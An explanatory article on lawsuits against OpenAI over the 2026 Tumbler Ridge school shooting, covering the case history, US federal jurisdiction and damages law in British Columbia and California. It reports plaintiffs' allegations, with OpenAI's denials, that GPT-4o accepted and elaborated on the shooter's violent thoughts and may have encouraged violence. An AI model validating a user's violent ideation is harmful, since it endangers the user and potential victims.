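# Why Canadian families sued OpenAI in a US federal court over the Tumbler Ridge shooting

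## What happened in Tumbler Ridge, and who is suing OpenAI in San Francisco?

Tumbler Ridge is a mining town in northern British Columbia (B.C.), Canada. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people there, six of them at the town's secondary school. Eight months earlier OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had closed the shooter's account because of conversations about gun violence, but it did not tell the police.

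Injured survivors, witnesses and relatives of the dead have since sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They filed in a US federal court in San Francisco, although almost everything in the story is Canadian except the company and the decision at the centre of it. OpenAI wants the courts of British Columbia to hear the cases instead.

### The shooting

Authorities say the shooter first killed two relatives at home, a mother and an 11-year-old half-brother, and then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School with a long gun and a modified handgun (Brumfiel, 2026, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*). There, the shooter killed five students and a staff member, and then died by suicide. The Government of British Columbia (2026) puts the number of wounded at 27.

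Press counts of the dead vary slightly. Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026) gives a figure of nine, which includes the shooter. Eight victims died, though some reports wrongly place all eight deaths at the school.

Maya Gebala, who comes up often in the litigation, was 12 when she was shot three times at close range in the school library. She survived but was still in intensive care at the end of April. Her family was the first to sue.

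### Two ChatGPT accounts

The families and OpenAI agree on much of the account's history. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the shooter's account under a category the company describes as misuse of its models to further violence. OpenAI considered telling the police but decided against it. In February 2026, it said this was because the activity did not show an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, as reported in Global News' *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*. OpenAI closed the account, but the shooter opened a second one and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it learned of the second account only after the shooting, when it contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force.

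The families go further, alleging that members of OpenAI's safety team read the flagged conversations, concluded that the user posed a credible threat to real people, and urged the company to call the RCMP. They say Altman and other leaders overruled the team. According to Reuters, the plaintiffs in at least one of the April complaints cited a February Wall Street Journal article about OpenAI's internal discussions. So the families' most damaging allegation began with a newspaper's reporting, and they still needed OpenAI's own records to prove it.

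The families also allege that OpenAI did not report the user because doing so would have set a precedent. OpenAI would then have had to report every user its staff caught planning violence, they say, which would have shown the public how many such users there were while the company was preparing a stock-market listing that could value it at nearly $1 trillion. OpenAI says the account did not meet its criteria for a referral.

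In September a second group of plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, made the decision and that Altman ratified it. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes the key passage, in which the plaintiffs say "on information and belief" that the decision came from Lehane or someone in Lehane's chain of command. Lawyers use that phrase for things their clients believe but cannot yet show from first-hand knowledge.

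OpenAI denied this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that Lehane had no part in the original referral decision, that the investigators report to Kwon and not to Lehane, and that political and public-relations considerations play no role. In the passages Bond quotes, Kwon does not address the older and more important allegation that the investigators recommended calling the police and somebody above them said no.

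The families and OpenAI also disagree about whether the company banned the shooter at all. OpenAI says that it did and that the shooter got around the ban. The families say OpenAI only "deactivates" accounts and then explains how to come back. *Families of shooting victims file suit*, published by the local news site Tumbler RidgeLines, carries a release from the families' US lawyers. It says OpenAI emails users whose accounts it has closed and tells them to wait 30 days and register again with the same address. The release adds that, according to a public OpenAI document, people who don't want to wait can register with a different address. If that is right, OpenAI is in a worse position than if it had merely lost track of a determined evader, because it could hardly call the new account a surprise after sending the shooter instructions for opening one.

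In an open letter dated 24 April 2026, which a Tumbler Ridge newspaper published, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the account. Maya Gebala's mother, Cia, publicly refused the apology. In the letter, he admits only that OpenAI did not alert law enforcement, which nobody disputed, and does not concede that the law required it to.

Four days later, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. That is very close to the test it says it applied to the shooter in June 2025. The company also says it has since improved how it assesses threats, escalates them and detects people who return after a ban. Because the written standard sounds much the same, much of the dispute is about how OpenAI's staff applied it to the shooter.

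### The seven suits of 29 April

A civil suit in the United States starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff (the person suing) sets out what the defendant allegedly did and which legal claims follow from it. Each separate claim is called a "count". A complaint gives only the plaintiff's side, and no court has yet tested the allegations in the complaints against OpenAI.

In the United States, each state runs its own courts, which can hear almost any kind of case, while the separate federal courts take only certain kinds. On 29 April 2026 the families filed seven complaints in a federal court, the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has the cases in San Francisco. The defendants are OpenAI and Altman. Lehane is not a defendant, although the September plaintiffs give the global affairs team a lot of attention.

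The families are represented by Rice Parsons Leoni & Elliott of Vancouver and Edelson PC of Chicago. John Rice of the Vancouver firm leads on the Canadian side, and Edelson PC's founder, Jay Edelson, is lead counsel in San Francisco. On a page advertising for clients, Edelson PC (2026) says it brought the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI and has filed more novel cases against AI companies than any other firm. That record would help explain why a Vancouver firm would want it as a partner.

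The seven suits probably concern six people who were killed and one who was injured. The list in Tumbler RidgeLines names Maya Gebala, who survived, and Shannda Aviugana-Durand, Zoey Benoit, Ticaria Lampert, Abel Mwansa, Ezekiel Schofield and Kylie Smith. Those six match the number of people who died at the school, five students and a member of staff. Global News, however, counted five killed and two injured. None of the suits concerns the two relatives who died at the shooter's home. Gebala's parents had already sued OpenAI in the B.C. Supreme Court on 9 March, a case The Associated Press covered in *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). The family dropped that case for the one in California.

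The claims in the complaints fall into a few families:

- **Negligence.** The plaintiffs must show that OpenAI owed them a duty of care, that it broke the duty, and that the breach caused their loss. The alleged breach is mainly the failure to tell the RCMP.
- **Product liability.** This is the law on harm from defective products. A maker can be liable for a dangerous design or for missing warnings, in some cases even if it took reasonable care. The product here is ChatGPT, and in particular GPT-4o, the model that the families say the shooter used.
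- **Aiding and abetting.** The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI assisted the shooting itself, which is a heavier charge than carelessness.
- **Breach of California's business code.** The code includes the state's ban on unlawful and unfair business practices, and a court can use it to order a company to change what it does.
- **Wrongful death.** In the suits over the six people who died, relatives claim for what they themselves lost.

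The first two claims rest on different allegations. The negligence claim is that staff saw a danger, managers kept quiet, and the police never got the chance to act. That claim would hold even if ChatGPT had answered the shooter perfectly well. The product claim is about the software itself, so it would hold even if nobody at OpenAI had read the conversations. Brumfiel reported that the Gebala family alleges OpenAI built GPT-4o to accept and elaborate on users' violent thoughts when it should have challenged them or pointed the user to real-world help.

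The second account, that ChatGPT pushed the shooter towards violence, had less evidence behind it in April because the lawyers had not read the chats. Edelson told reporters he was "very convinced" that the logs would support it once the lawyers saw them. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, was sceptical of the whole approach. He told Brumfiel that the cause of an atrocity is often unclear, and that the real issue in suits like these is free speech, not defective products.

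The families argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger, citing three earlier attacks whose perpetrators had allegedly used ChatGPT beforehand: an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, a shooting at Florida State University that April, and a stabbing at a Finnish school in May. All three happened before OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, but OpenAI may not have known by then about ChatGPT's alleged role in each of them. The families also compare the company to Ford, which kept selling the Pinto in the 1970s after its engineers had warned about the fuel tank.

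The plaintiffs are seeking an unspecified amount of money and a court order requiring OpenAI to overhaul its safety practices and refer threats to the police. They requested a jury in all seven complaints. In April, the lawyers expected trials in 2027.

### From seven suits to 41

On the day the seven suits were filed, Edelson told Reuters of plans for another two dozen in the coming weeks. In their announcement in Tumbler RidgeLines, the lawyers promised "over two dozen cases", which they would file "in waves".

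The second wave of plaintiffs came four months later. On 2 September thirty more people sued, including students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school during the attack. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the new total at 37. Most of the first group had lost a child or another close relative, while many of the new plaintiffs are suing over what they saw and lived through. Courts have often been warier of claims for psychological harm than of claims for death or a gunshot wound. One of the new plaintiffs, the seventh-grade teacher Deidre Rushlow, made the complaint public.

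In a statement in Tumbler RidgeLines' *Thirty more lawsuits against OpenAI*, Rice said the new plaintiffs first want every chat between the shooter and ChatGPT and all internal records on why OpenAI did not call the Canadian authorities. The San Francisco court has ordered the chats unsealed. The plaintiffs also want compensation and punitive damages (money awarded to punish a defendant) on a "historic" scale, and court-ordered safety reforms, including mandatory reports to police of foreseeable and imminent violence.

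David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said on 3 September that the thirty new suits were the result of OpenAI walking away from a mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). (In a mediation, a neutral person helps the two sides look for a settlement.) Eby called the company's conduct inexcusable and disgraceful. His account calls for some caution, because his government was preparing its own case against OpenAI and Edelson had announced more than two dozen further suits in April. A failed mediation could well explain why the suits arrived in September, but the lawyers had planned them long before. OpenAI's Kwon had said the day before Eby spoke that the company was approaching the litigation with respect for the families and would keep engaging in good faith with the legal process. Kwon did not mention a mediation in the statement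 as Bond quotes it.

The province had been preparing to sue since the summer. On 7 July its attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced that it had hired lawyers in B.C. and California in the hope of securing support for the town, according to CP24's *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy, attorney general says* (2026). The province wants to hold OpenAI accountable because it believes the company missed a chance to prevent the attack, and Sharma said the government had a responsibility to act on such serious concerns. The province also wants help with rebuilding, including the construction of a new school. By September, Sharma was complaining that OpenAI's leaders had made commitments to the community but had not followed them with meaningful action.

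Eby said the province would join the litigation only as long as this did not get in the way of the families' access to justice, and Sharma said the province's case was separate from theirs and could run in parallel. Sharma announced the suit on 21 September, according to *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California* (Mall, 2026). Its core is the same as the families' negligence claim. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province is suing OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities about the shooter's chats.

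By then OpenAI had taken its first major step in court, filing dozens of motions to dismiss the lawsuits. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported the filings on 18 September. A motion to dismiss asks the judge to end a case before trial, often on the grounds that the plaintiff would have no valid claim even if every allegation were true. In these motions, OpenAI argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. On 21 September, British Columbia's own government announced that it was suing in California.

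The local school district has filed a suit as well, and by November there were 41 in all.

### Main dates

- **June 2025:** OpenAI flags and closes the shooter's first account and does not tell the police.
- **10 February 2026:** The shooter kills eight people in Tumbler Ridge.
- **9 March:** Maya Gebala's parents sue OpenAI in the B.C. Supreme Court.
- **24 April:** Altman apologises to the town.
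- **29 April:** Seven families sue OpenAI and Altman in the San Francisco court.
- **7 July:** The province announces that it has hired lawyers in B.C. and California.
- **2 September:** Thirty students and educators sue, which brings the total to 37.
- **18 September:** News breaks that OpenAI has asked the San Francisco court to dismiss the cases in favour of the courts of British Columbia.
- **21 September:** The province announces its own suit in California.
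- **November:** The number of suits stands at 41.

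## What gives a US federal court power over claims by Canadians?

A US federal court can hear a case only if Congress has given it power over that kind of dispute. Many cases qualify because the plaintiff sues under a federal law. The families' claims of negligence, product liability and wrongful death instead fall under state law or, if OpenAI's view prevails, British Columbia law, so the court's power depends on the parties' citizenship. Congress lets federal courts hear disputes between foreign citizens and citizens of a US state, a power lawyers call alienage jurisdiction. Congress first granted a version of it in 1789, when foreign creditors did not trust state courts to enforce debts owed to them.

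The court also needs power over each defendant (personal jurisdiction), and the plaintiffs must file in the right federal district (venue). Both requirements are easy to meet here because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. OpenAI's citizenship is harder to determine.

### Canadians against Californians

The families rely on section 1332(a)(2) of Title 28 of the US Code. It covers suits between citizens of a US state and "citizens or subjects of a foreign state" where more than $75,000 is in dispute.

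The families should meet the requirement that more than $75,000 be at stake. Judges accept the amount a plaintiff claims in good faith unless the claim is legally certain to be worth less. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the individual plaintiffs themselves argue that B.C.'s wrongful death rules could leave some families with little more than funeral costs, which would be well under $75,000. But the court looks at what they could reasonably claim on the day they filed, and they are claiming under California law and seeking punitive damages.

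The citizenship requirement is stricter. A federal court has no power under this rule if there are foreign citizens on both sides and Americans on only one, even if the foreigners come from different countries. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind the San Francisco court, held in *Faysound v. United Coconut Chemicals* (1989) that a foreign plaintiff cannot use this jurisdiction against a foreign defendant, even if there is also an American defendant.

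Courts generally treat someone with both US and Canadian citizenship as an American when applying this rule. But an American who has settled in British Columbia is not a citizen of any US state, so such a plaintiff would fit neither half of the rule and would have to sue in a state court. Because the plaintiffs filed separate suits, this problem would end only the affected plaintiff's federal case.

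### Who owns OpenAI OpCo?

A corporation is a citizen of the state or country where it is incorporated and of the one where it has its principal place of business, usually its headquarters. Congress wrote that rule for corporations, and courts have not extended it to limited liability companies (LLCs), a newer form of business whose owners are called members.

In *Johnson v. Columbia Properties Anchorage* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that an LLC has the citizenship of every one of its members. If a member is itself an LLC, the court looks at that LLC's members, and so on until it reaches people or corporations. Neither the size of a member's stake nor the LLC's address matters.

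One of the defendants, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, has its office in San Francisco, but its citizenship for purposes of jurisdiction depends on its members. A single Canadian member would put Canadians on both sides of the case, so the families allege in their complaint that no member of OpenAI OpCo is a citizen or subject of Canada.

That wording isn't enough, because the families need to allege that every member is a citizen of a US state. A Japanese or German member would defeat jurisdiction just as a Canadian would, and the allegation does not rule one out. The same wording would be enough in a purely American case, where a Texan suing an LLC has to show only that none of its members is a Texan. The Ninth Circuit is lenient with plaintiffs who can't find out who the members are, but that doesn't change what the families have to allege. In *Carolina Casualty v. Team Equipment* (2014), the court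 let a plaintiff plead citizenship on information and belief when the defendants held the facts.

The families can fix this drafting problem, because Section 1653 of the same title lets a party amend a faulty statement about jurisdiction, even on appeal. If the company actually had a foreign member when the families sued, the problem would be much more serious, because no amendment could change who owned the company at that time.

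OpenAI has had foreign owners. In 2023 Mark Walters sued one of its companies, OpenAI, LLC, in a Georgia state court over false statements ChatGPT had produced about him. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, so it had to show that none of the company's direct or indirect members was a citizen of Georgia. It told the judge that two companies further up the ownership chain, OpenAI Holdings, LLC and Aestas Management Company, LLC, had some members who were "citizens of other countries", according to *Judge Demands List of All Indirect Co-Owners of OpenAI* on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. The judge wanted every member's name. OpenAI replied that it was "not in a position to provide further information" and stopped trying to keep the case in federal court, according to the blog's *"Large Libel Model" Lawsuit Against OpenAI Headed Back to Georgia Court*.

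On those facts, Canadians could not have sued OpenAI in federal court under section 1332(a)(2). The structure has since changed. The Wikimedia contributor Domdomegg, in *OpenAI corporate structure*, quotes a November 2025 disclosure in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to that disclosure, a company between OpenAI OpCo and those foreign owners converted from an LLC into a corporation, OAI Corporation, in September 2023. The conversion matters because the search for members stops at a corporation, whose citizenship does not depend on where its shareholders live.

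A more recent document also supports the families. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), which the company filed in California in January because it was sponsoring a political committee on AI and child safety, lists OpenAI Global, LLC as the holder of 99% of OpenAI OpCo. It lists Microsoft Corporation and OAI Corporation as the two members of OpenAI Global. The November disclosure instead names OpenAI Global HoldCo, Inc. as the second owner and describes Microsoft as having a financial interest. In both documents, the owners at that level are corporations. Microsoft is a Washington company. If the others are also American, which seems likely, this 99% stake gives OpenAI OpCo no foreign citizenship.

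The remaining 1% may be a rounding difference, or it may belong to someone the form did not require OpenAI to list. Even a tiny stake counts, so a foreign citizen holding it would defeat jurisdiction over OpenAI OpCo. The families would also have a harder time establishing jurisdiction over OpenAI Holdings, LLC, because that company sits above OAI Corporation and has its own individual members.

Since December 2022, a federal rule has required each party in a case like this to name everyone whose citizenship counts as its own, unless the judge excuses it. Judge Corley should therefore be able to learn whose citizenship counts as OpenAI's. In Walters's case, OpenAI could avoid giving the names by letting the suit go back to state court. It can't do that in San Francisco, because the families filed in federal court.

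### Personal jurisdiction and venue

In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), 22 residents of Argentina sued the German carmaker Daimler in California, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary had helped the military dictatorship kidnap, torture and kill workers. The US Supreme Court threw the case out because Daimler was not "at home" in California. Except in unusual circumstances, a company is at home only where it is incorporated or has its principal place of business, and courts there can hear any claim against it.

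The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are also foreigners suing in California over violence abroad, but OpenAI is at home there. Courts apply much the same test to LLCs, and OpenAI runs its business from San Francisco, so the California court has power over the company even for a shooting in Canada. An individual is at home where he lives permanently, which for Altman is California.

Venue rests on similar facts. Plaintiffs can sue in a federal district where one defendant lives if all the defendants live in that state, or in a district where a substantial part of the events took place. The Northern District of California, which includes San Francisco, should qualify on the first ground, and the second is also strong for the negligence claim. According to McIntyre, the individual plaintiffs told the court on 5 November that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the shooter's account was based in California.

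### How can a Canadian province sue there?

The province is not a citizen of anywhere, so it needs a different rule. Section 1332(a)(4) lets a "foreign state" sue citizens of US states in federal court, with the same $75,000 minimum. Section 1603(a), part of a 1976 law mainly about when Americans can sue foreign governments, defines "foreign state" to include political subdivisions, such as provinces, as well as agencies and instrumentalities. The local school district probably qualifies as an agency or instrumentality if it is not a political subdivision itself.

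This gives British Columbia an option that US states lack. Florida sued OpenAI in June, as Bond noted, but a US state can't use the citizenship rules to get into federal court because it is not a citizen of itself.

Section 1332(a)(4) is the obvious basis for the province's suit. It requires the defendants to be citizens of US states, so a foreign member of OpenAI OpCo would be a problem here, as it would in the families' cases. A foreign government that sues in an American court also loses its immunity from counterclaims about the same events. OpenAI could try to bring one over the province's conduct before the shooting, if it could find a valid claim.

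The province had considered its options beforehand. In a July press release, its US law firm, Stranch, Jennings & Garvey, said its job included assessing "jurisdictional strategies" in California. When asked why the province had filed in the United States, Sharma said that OpenAI had made its decision there not to report the shooter, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. That is a good reason to sue in California, but it would apply equally to a state court there.

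### Why federal court and not state court?

The families could have avoided the question of LLC members' citizenship by suing in California's state courts, which can hear a case regardless of the parties' citizenship. Edelson PC had already sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025, on behalf of the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

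The Raines had no way into federal court because they are Californians who were suing a Californian company under state law, so their case is less of a precedent than it looks. Edelson PC's other cases are more useful for comparison. The firm also represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions, and that case is in state court. But it sued Google on behalf of the father of a man who died in Florida in the same federal court that the Tumbler Ridge families used. The firm has therefore used both state and federal courts for people from outside California. Its website describes these cases but doesn't explain the choice of court, so what follows is inference.

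The families chose to sue in federal court; OpenAI did not move the case there. A defendant can often move a case from state to federal court, as OpenAI tried to do with Walters, but generally not when federal jurisdiction depends on the parties' citizenship and a defendant is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff sued. Because Altman is a citizen of California, the families could probably have stayed in state court if they had sued there.

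Judge Corley has the Tumbler Ridge cases, and rulings in one can guide the rest. Having a single judge may have attracted the families to federal court, but it is a modest advantage at best because California's state courts can also group related cases.

The lawyers may also have been reassured by a ruling on 13 April, 16 days before they filed. The estate of Adams's son had brought its own federal suit against OpenAI. Judge Richard Seeborg of the same court let it proceed despite the mother's case in state court, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). The ruling showed that a judge in that court was willing to keep a ChatGPT death case, although the lawyers had probably chosen a court by then.

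One drawback of federal court for plaintiffs is that a jury normally has to be unanimous, while nine of 12 jurors are enough in a California state court. Suing in federal court also doesn't avoid forum non conveniens, the doctrine that lets a court with jurisdiction leave a case to a better-placed court elsewhere, because California's state courts have their own version. These points don't make a compelling case for federal court, so the lawyers probably had a practical reason they haven't disclosed.

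### Has OpenAI contested jurisdiction?

OpenAI apparently does not dispute the court's power over it, going by press accounts of its motions. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) covered the forum motion on 2 September, before the dozens of filings that made the news later that month. OpenAI argued that the witnesses and much of the evidence are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a California court's subpoenas. That argument concerns the better place for a trial, not the court's power to hold one. In the motions quoted by Weichel, the company even refers to California's interest in "regulating companies headquartered in the state", and its headquarters there give the court power over it.

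On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits on grounds other than jurisdiction. McIntyre reports that they argued that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, protects conversations with chatbots, and that they had no duty to warn the police.

If OpenAI left personal jurisdiction and venue out of that motion, it has almost certainly lost the right to raise them. But the parties can't waive subject-matter jurisdiction, the court's power over this kind of dispute, and either side or the judge can raise it at any time, even after a trial.

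In *Grupo Dataflux v. Atlas Global Group* (2004), a Texas partnership lost a $750,000 jury verdict against a Mexican company because the federal court had no power over the case when it was filed. Two of the partners were Mexican at the time, which put Mexicans on both sides. They left before the trial, but the Supreme Court held that only the partners' citizenship on the day of filing mattered.

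If the same thing happened to the families, they could start again in state court. But California normally allows two years to sue over a death or injury, so their deadline would be February 2028. After that, they would need a judge to excuse the delay because they had first sued in the wrong court. They would do better to get the full list of OpenAI OpCo's members on the record now.

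## How much could the families recover in British Columbia, and how much in California?

Money is the first reason the families' lawyers give for suing in California. When the Vancouver firm announced the seven suits in April, it cited the Canadian caps on damages for pain and suffering and a record punitive award of only C$1.5 million, as Energeticcity.ca's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C., families sue Altman and OpenAI over shooting* reported. The firm added that most relatives of a wrongfully killed child get nothing under B.C. law. In July, John Rice said that damages in B.C. are "massively dwarfed by the opportunity for damages available in California" (Mach, 2026, *Broader remedies, no caps on damages*).

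Rice is right about parents who lost a child, but the difference is much smaller for a child who survived with a severe brain injury. Most of the money in that kind of case pays for care and lost earnings, which neither B.C. nor California caps. This comparison assumes that a California court would apply California's law on damages, but it might apply B.C.'s instead.

### The Canadian cap on pain and suffering

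Canadian courts cap an injured person's non-pecuniary damages, which are money for pain, suffering and loss of enjoyment of life (US lawyers call these noneconomic damages). They do not cap damages for financial losses.

The Supreme Court of Canada set the ceiling on non-pecuniary damages in three 1978 cases. Two of the plaintiffs, Andrews and Thornton, were young men with quadriplegia, and Thornton had hurt his neck in a gym class at a B.C. school. The third, Diane Teno, had suffered severe brain damage when a car hit her as a small child. The court allowed each of them C$100,000 and said in *Andrews v. Grand & Toy* that this should be the upper limit except in exceptional circumstances. *Popping the Cap*, a 2020 article in McGill University's health law journal, quotes that passage and sets out arguments for abolishing the limit.

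Courts adjust the figure for inflation. The law firm Blakes put it at about C$390,000 in 2020, and Rice told Mach it was roughly C$475,000 in July 2026. Mondaq's *Sexual assault claims no cap on pain and suffering damages* gives C$490,000, a difference too small to matter here.

The phrase "exceptional circumstances" has given judges very little room to exceed the cap. In *Lindal v. Lindal*, a B.C. trial judge thought a man's depression and paranoia after his injury justified C$135,000, but the B.C. Court of Appeal cut the award to the cap. The Supreme Court then reaffirmed the cap, according to a *Case Comment* in the McGill Law Journal. In *Lee v. Dawson* (2006), a B.C. jury awarded C$2 million for non-pecuniary loss, and the trial judge reduced it to the cap, then C$294,600. The Court of Appeal upheld the reduction and rejected the argument that the cap violated Canada's constitution.

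Courts have made exceptions for sexual assault and defamation. The families could ask for another, but their main claim is for negligence that led to physical injury, the kind of claim the Supreme Court considered in 1978.

The cap applies to a fairly small part of a catastrophic injury award. Andrews's losses came to C$817,344 in all, according to Case Brief Wiki, so the C$100,000 for non-pecuniary loss was about an eighth of the total. The rest was mostly for care and lost earnings. (He received 75% of the total.)

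Both British Columbia and California limit what relatives can claim when the injured person survives. In *Henry v. British Columbia* (2016), the chief justice of the B.C. Supreme Court held that a man's daughters could not claim for the loss of his love and guidance because he had not died, according to *Family Compensation Damages Limited to Wrongful Death*. In *Baxter v. Superior Court* (1977), California's Supreme Court likewise refused to let the parents of an injured child claim for lost companionship.

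### What does B.C. law pay when someone dies?

British Columbia's *Family Compensation Act* (1996) lets the spouse, parents and children of someone who has died claim for their own losses. "Parent" includes grandparents and step-parents, but brothers and sisters cannot claim under the Act. The court must award damages in proportion to "the injury resulting from the death", and the Act separately allows medical and funeral expenses.

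Those words don't rule out payment for grief or lost companionship, but judges count only financial losses, following an 1852 English ruling on a similar statute. A widow can therefore claim the income her husband would have brought home. Parents who lose a 12-year-old can rarely show that the child would have supported them, so they get funeral costs and perhaps a small sum for help they could have expected later in life.

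Rice told Mach that there is "almost nothing" to recover for a child's death under the Act. That fairly summarizes the Act, but parents in B.C. can also sue for their own psychological injury. They would need to prove a serious and lasting condition. B.C. courts have also usually required the parent to have been at the scene during the event or immediately afterward, and hearing the news elsewhere has generally not been enough. A parent who met that test could recover non-pecuniary damages up to the cap.

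The other possible plaintiff is the dead child's estate, which could bring a survival action, a claim that the dead person could have brought and that the estate or a successor carries on. B.C. Supreme Court judge Lauri Ann Fenlon explained in *Richard v. British Columbia* (2014) that B.C. law bars an estate from recovering non-financial losses, including pain and suffering. The estate can still claim the dead person's financial losses up to the moment of death, but for a child who died at the scene those are close to zero. The Vancouver firm's statement in April that the children's estates cannot bring claims for damages in B.C. is therefore slightly too strong, but right about the result.

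B.C. is unusual even within Canada in not allowing bereavement damages. In *Family Compensation Act* (2014), the B.C. branch of the Canadian Bar Association called their absence "offensive and inexplicable" to families. At the time, Alberta set these damages at C$82,000 for a spouse or for the parents to share, and Saskatchewan set them at C$30,000 for each parent. Ontario sets no fixed sum. Its Court of Appeal has upheld C$250,000 to each parent for lost companionship and another C$250,000 each for mental distress, according to *Comparing Other Provinces*, a page by In Their Name, which campaigns for reform in B.C. The bereaved parents would have had a much weaker financial reason to sue in California if the shooting had happened in Ontario.

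The province has had several chances to change the Act. Its law reform commission recommended replacing it in 1994, and the government consulted the public in 2007 but left the law on damages unchanged. In 2024 Mike Bernier, who represented Tumbler Ridge in the provincial legislature, introduced the *Family Compensation Amendment Act, 2024*, a private member's bill. It would have added siblings to the list of claimants and given spouses, parents and children compensation for grief and lost companionship, within limits set by regulation. The bill did not become law. The provincial government is therefore responsible for a law that gives the families one of their best reasons to sue in California, where the province is now suing OpenAI too.

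### What does California pay?

California has no general cap on noneconomic damages. The one important exception is its cap for medical malpractice, which protects health-care providers and so should not help OpenAI. Mach gives that cap as US$250,000, but the state has raised it every year since 2023, and for 2026 it is US$470,000 for an injury and US$650,000 for a death.

In California, the parents of a child who dies can normally bring a wrongful-death claim, but siblings cannot if a parent is alive. Under the state's statute, the court is to award whatever is "just" in the circumstances. Neither this statute nor the B.C. Act mentions companionship, but California's judges read theirs more generously, so a jury can award money for the love, companionship, comfort and moral support the parents have lost. The jury is not supposed to compensate them for their grief, although jurors probably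 find it hard to separate grief from those losses. The jury sets one sum for all the relatives, and the judge divides it if they can't agree on how to share it.

California is stricter than most US states about damages for what a person suffered before dying. Its *Code of Civil Procedure section 377.34* limits a survival action to the losses the person sustained before death, plus any punitive damages, and excludes pain and suffering. According to Insurance Journal (2026), plaintiffs sometimes call this a "death discount", because a defendant owes less if the victim dies before judgment. A 2021 law lifted the exclusion for suits filed from the start of 2022 to the end of 2025, but it applies again to suits filed after that.

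The Tumbler Ridge suits missed that window because the shooting took place almost six weeks after it closed. DLA Piper's *SB 447 has expired* (2026) confirms that plaintiffs can no longer recover damages for pain and suffering in survival actions filed since 1 January.

In June 2025, California's Senate passed a bill to extend the window. According to CalMatters' *SB 29* (2025), the sponsors first wanted to make the change permanent, but by September they had cut the extension to one year, ending on 1 January 2027. Even that version would have covered the suits filed in April and September 2026, but the bill went to the Assembly's inactive file four days after the last amendment. The Daily Journal's *Consumer attorneys plan new push to make survival action damages permanent* reported that California's trial lawyers planned to bring the measure back in June 2026. A new law would help these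 families only if it applied to suits already filed.

Neither British Columbia nor California currently lets the estates recover damages for what the children went through before they died. The April statement gives the treatment of estates as a reason to leave B.C., but suing in California doesn't help with this kind of loss. It does let the estates seek punitive damages, which they can't do in B.C.

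### Punitive damages

Canadian courts can award punitive damages for malicious or highly reprehensible conduct, and no statute or precedent caps them. But the Supreme Court of Canada held in *Whiten v. Pilot Insurance* (2002) that judges and juries should award them only if compensation alone is not enough to punish and deter the defendant, and should award no more than is needed to do so. The court restored a C$1 million award against an insurer that had accused a family of burning down their own house. Around 2020, the law firm Blakes described C$1 million as the highest award upheld on appeal. Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld C$1.5 million against another insurer in 2023, which fits the record that Rice and his firm cite.

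That record leaves out Quebec, where the Court of Appeal upheld about C$131 million in punitive damages against three tobacco companies in 2019. But Quebec has its own legislation on punitive damages, and the class included more than 900,000 smokers, so the award is a poor guide to what one family could get in B.C.

B.C. law probably bars the bereaved families from recovering any punitive damages. CBABC cites a 1999 B.C. Court of Appeal decision as making clear that such damages are not available for wrongful death. Maya Gebala and other survivors could still seek them. Rice told Mach that even ten times the Canadian record would be only C$15 million, and that OpenAI had just raised more than $100 billion. He has a point about deterrence, since an award of that size would barely affect OpenAI's finances.

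In California, section 3294 of the Civil Code sets the rules for punitive damages. The plaintiff must prove "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must also show that an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or ratified the wrongful act.

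Under this last rule, punitive damages may depend on who at OpenAI decided not to call the police, or approved that decision. The September plaintiffs allege that Altman "ratified" it, using the statute's word. If a mid-level employee made the decision and nobody senior approved it, the families could win full compensation but no punitive damages.

California doesn't allow punitive damages in a wrongful-death claim, except against a defendant convicted of a felony for the killing. Otherwise, bereaved parents have to seek them through the child's estate, in a survival action. The estate can recover them only if the child incurred some loss before death, such as a medical bill or damaged property.

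In the civil case against O. J. Simpson, for example, a jury in 1997 awarded Ronald Goldman's parents US$8.5 million for his wrongful death. It also awarded each of the two victims' estates US$12.5 million in punitive damages, even though the estates' own compensation was a trivial sum for damaged clothing and other belongings. A California appeals court upheld the awards in 2001.

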